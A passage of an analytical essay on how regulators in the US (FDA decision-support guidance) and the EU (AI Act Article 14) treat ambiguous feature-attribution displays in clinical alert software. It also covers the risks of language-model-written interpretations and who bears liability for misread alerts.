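For an urgent alert, US regulators don't assume that the bedside clinician can check the software's reasons. They expect the manufacturer to satisfy the FDA instead, but that doesn't guarantee much evidence from patients. Lunde (2026), in *1,357 AI medical devices cleared, 3 actually tested on patient outcomes*, could link only 34 of the 1,357 devices to registered prospective trials.

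Some systems fall between the two groups. The January revision moved urgency from the third criterion to the fourth, but Covington's *5 Key Takeaways from FDA's Revised Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Software Guidance* (2026) points out that the FDA still hasn't explained when a decision is "time critical". The York model, for example, predicts readiness for breathing tube removal within an hour, but the removal is usually planned.

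### Whether an ambiguous list allows an independent review

For slower decisions, the exemption depends on whether the professional can review the basis of a recommendation. The FDA recommends that developers identify the inputs, describe the algorithm and its validation in plain language, and point out missing or unexpected values. In another of its examples, software that suggests follow-up after a mammogram fails the fourth criterion, partly because the doctor can't see which key variables influenced the suggestions.

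An attribution list would supply the key variables, but the FDA also considers it helpful for professionals to understand clearly how the software applied its logic to the patient. "Heart rate +1" doesn't show this, since it fits at least three rules. A list would come closer to meeting the recommendations if it stated the baseline and gave separate scores for level and trend. Flagging missing values would also help in the earlier lactate example, where the model responded to the test being ordered.

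The guidance isn't binding, and developers may meet the criterion in other ways. The FDA suggests that some developers may need to test their software with users. These tests would be more useful if they included the harder questions proposed earlier, such as what the model had reacted to.

### What EU law requires

Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act requires companies that provide high-risk systems to make human oversight possible. According to the text reproduced by the law firm Mishcon de Reya, the people in charge of oversight must be able to understand the system's capacities and limitations, stay aware of automation bias and "correctly interpret" the output, taking into account the interpretation tools available.

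Hospitals can't rely on these duties yet. According to Cooley's *Digital AI Omnibus Delays Key Deadlines, Introduces New Rules* (2026), an amending regulation took effect on 27 July 2026. Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) reports that the regulation moved the high-risk deadlines to 2 December 2027 for systems in a list of sensitive uses and to 2 August 2028 for AI in products that already have their own safety laws, such as medical devices.

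The requirements for medical devices may change again before then. Taylor Wessing's *Update AI-enabled medical devices and IVDs confirmed as high risk* (2026), written before the amendment became law, describes a pending proposal from the European Commission that would make medical device law the main framework for these products.

Whether an ambiguous list satisfies Article 14 depends on what counts as the output. If the output is only the risk estimate, a clinician can interpret "30% risk in the next 12 hours" correctly without knowing whether the model used a trend or a level. If the output includes the displayed reasons, and the list fits two contradictory interpretations, no one can tell from it which is correct. The article also requires only what is "appropriate and proportionate", and people can disagree about what that means.

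The second reading seems better for a display that presents the scores as reasons for an alert, because clinicians will use them as reasons. On either reading, the provider must make correct interpretation possible. *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (2025) quotes another part of Article 14, under which oversight is meant in particular for risks that remain after the provider has met the Act's other requirements. A provider that leaves clinicians to resolve an avoidable ambiguity is substituting their oversight for its own work.

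### When a language model writes the interpretation

A language model can turn the attributions and the patient's record into a short clinical paragraph. Doctors may well find such a paragraph persuasive, since doctors in the blood-transfusion experiment followed the advice more closely when it came with a clinical interpretation. For the patient whose heart rate went from 110 to 70, the paragraph might be: "The main reason for this alert is a falling heart rate, from 110 to 70 in six hours, which can precede circulatory collapse."

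This sentence makes four claims:

| Claim | Where it comes from |
| --- | --- |
| Heart rate raised the model's output | The attribution |
| The heart rate went from 110 to 70 in six hours | The patient's record |
| A falling heart rate can precede a collapse | Medical knowledge |
| The model reacted to the fall | Nothing the language model received |

The first three claims make the fourth sound well supported. Ordinary clinical prose also makes the mistake more likely. A display can show "heart rate +1" without describing the heart rate, but someone writing a sentence about it will usually call the heart rate low, high, rising or falling. Here the record shows a drop of 40 beats, so "falling" is the natural word.

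A program can check whether such text lists the inputs in the right order, gives the right direction for each and copies the numbers correctly. The example would pass all these checks, so a low error rate on them wouldn't show that the text was right about the trend.

A stricter test would use prediction models whose rules the researchers know. Suppose half the alerts come from Rule A and half from Rule C, and the language model always receives the same patient record and the same "heart rate +1". If it must name either the fall or the low value, it will name the fall with the same probability, p, under both rules. Naming the fall is right under Rule A and wrong under Rule C, so the share of correct texts is:

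½ × p + ½ × (1 − p) = ½

A more capable language model would also be right half the time, because the answer isn't in its input. It could avoid the error by writing that heart rate fell from 110 to 70 and raised the risk, but that the scores don't show whether the fall or the low value mattered. This explanation is less satisfying to read, and a developer who chose texts by clinicians' ratings might well reject it.

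If the language model can run the prediction model, it could run a counterfactual test and report the result within seconds. This would give the bedside clinician some of the panel's ability to test, though developers would still have to choose and check the tests in advance.

Regulators have not yet decided how to assess such text. In August 2026 the FDA published a discussion paper on medical devices with generative AI, asking for views on how to evaluate them before sale and monitor them afterwards. MedTech Dive later reported that no medical device on the market used generative AI in a regulated way.

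### Who is responsible for a wrong interpretation

Asking bedside clinicians to interpret a model can make them responsible for mistakes they could not have avoided. For example, a clinician might read "heart rate +1" as a response to a new drop in heart rate, when the model was responding to a low value caused by a beta-blocker. If the clinician then orders an invasive test and the patient suffers a complication, the hospital's records will show that the clinician saw an explanation and made the final decision. The manufacturer can say it supplied the reasons and left the judgement to a professional.

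In the United States, manufacturers also have a commercial reason to give clinicians this role. For decisions that aren't urgent, software can be exempt from regulation as a medical device only if clinicians can review the basis for its recommendations.

Provider groups have raised a similar objection about generative AI. *Developers, not doctors, should be held accountable for generative AI medical devices* (Vaidya, 2026) reports that they are lobbying the FDA to make technology companies responsible for the safety and performance of these devices, arguing that the makers are best equipped to evaluate them. The groups have an obvious interest in that outcome, but their argument applies well to attributions, because finding out what a model responded to requires running it on other inputs.

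The main reply is that only clinicians know the patient's situation. The developer of a warning system can't know that a nurse gave this patient a beta-blocker five hours ago if the record doesn't include it. *Toward trustworthy healthcare AI* reports that, in the study with 112 clinicians and developers mentioned earlier, the developers treated the training data as the source of truth, while the clinicians gave priority to the individual patient. If clinicians weren't responsible for judging an alert, they might have less reason to look for facts missing from the record.

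This is a good argument for leaving the treatment decision with the clinician, but not for also making the clinician work out what the model computed, which knowledge of the patient can't reveal. The two responsibilities can be separated. A clinician who knew about the drug and ignored it made a clinical mistake, whereas the manufacturer was at fault if the screen wrongly stated that the model had reacted to a fall. When the screen shows only "heart rate +1" and the clinician infers the rest, the manufacturer that left the score ambiguous and the hospital that approved the display should bear much of the responsibility, although a court might divide it differently.

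This division works only if the screen shows which interpretations someone has tested. Next to a score, it could display "tests show that this model responds to falls in heart rate" or "not tested: may reflect a fall or a low value". Clinicians would also need an easy way to report alerts that don't fit the stated interpretation, such as one that continues for hours while the heart rate stays at 70. The panel could then repeat its tests on similar patients and correct the text or the model.
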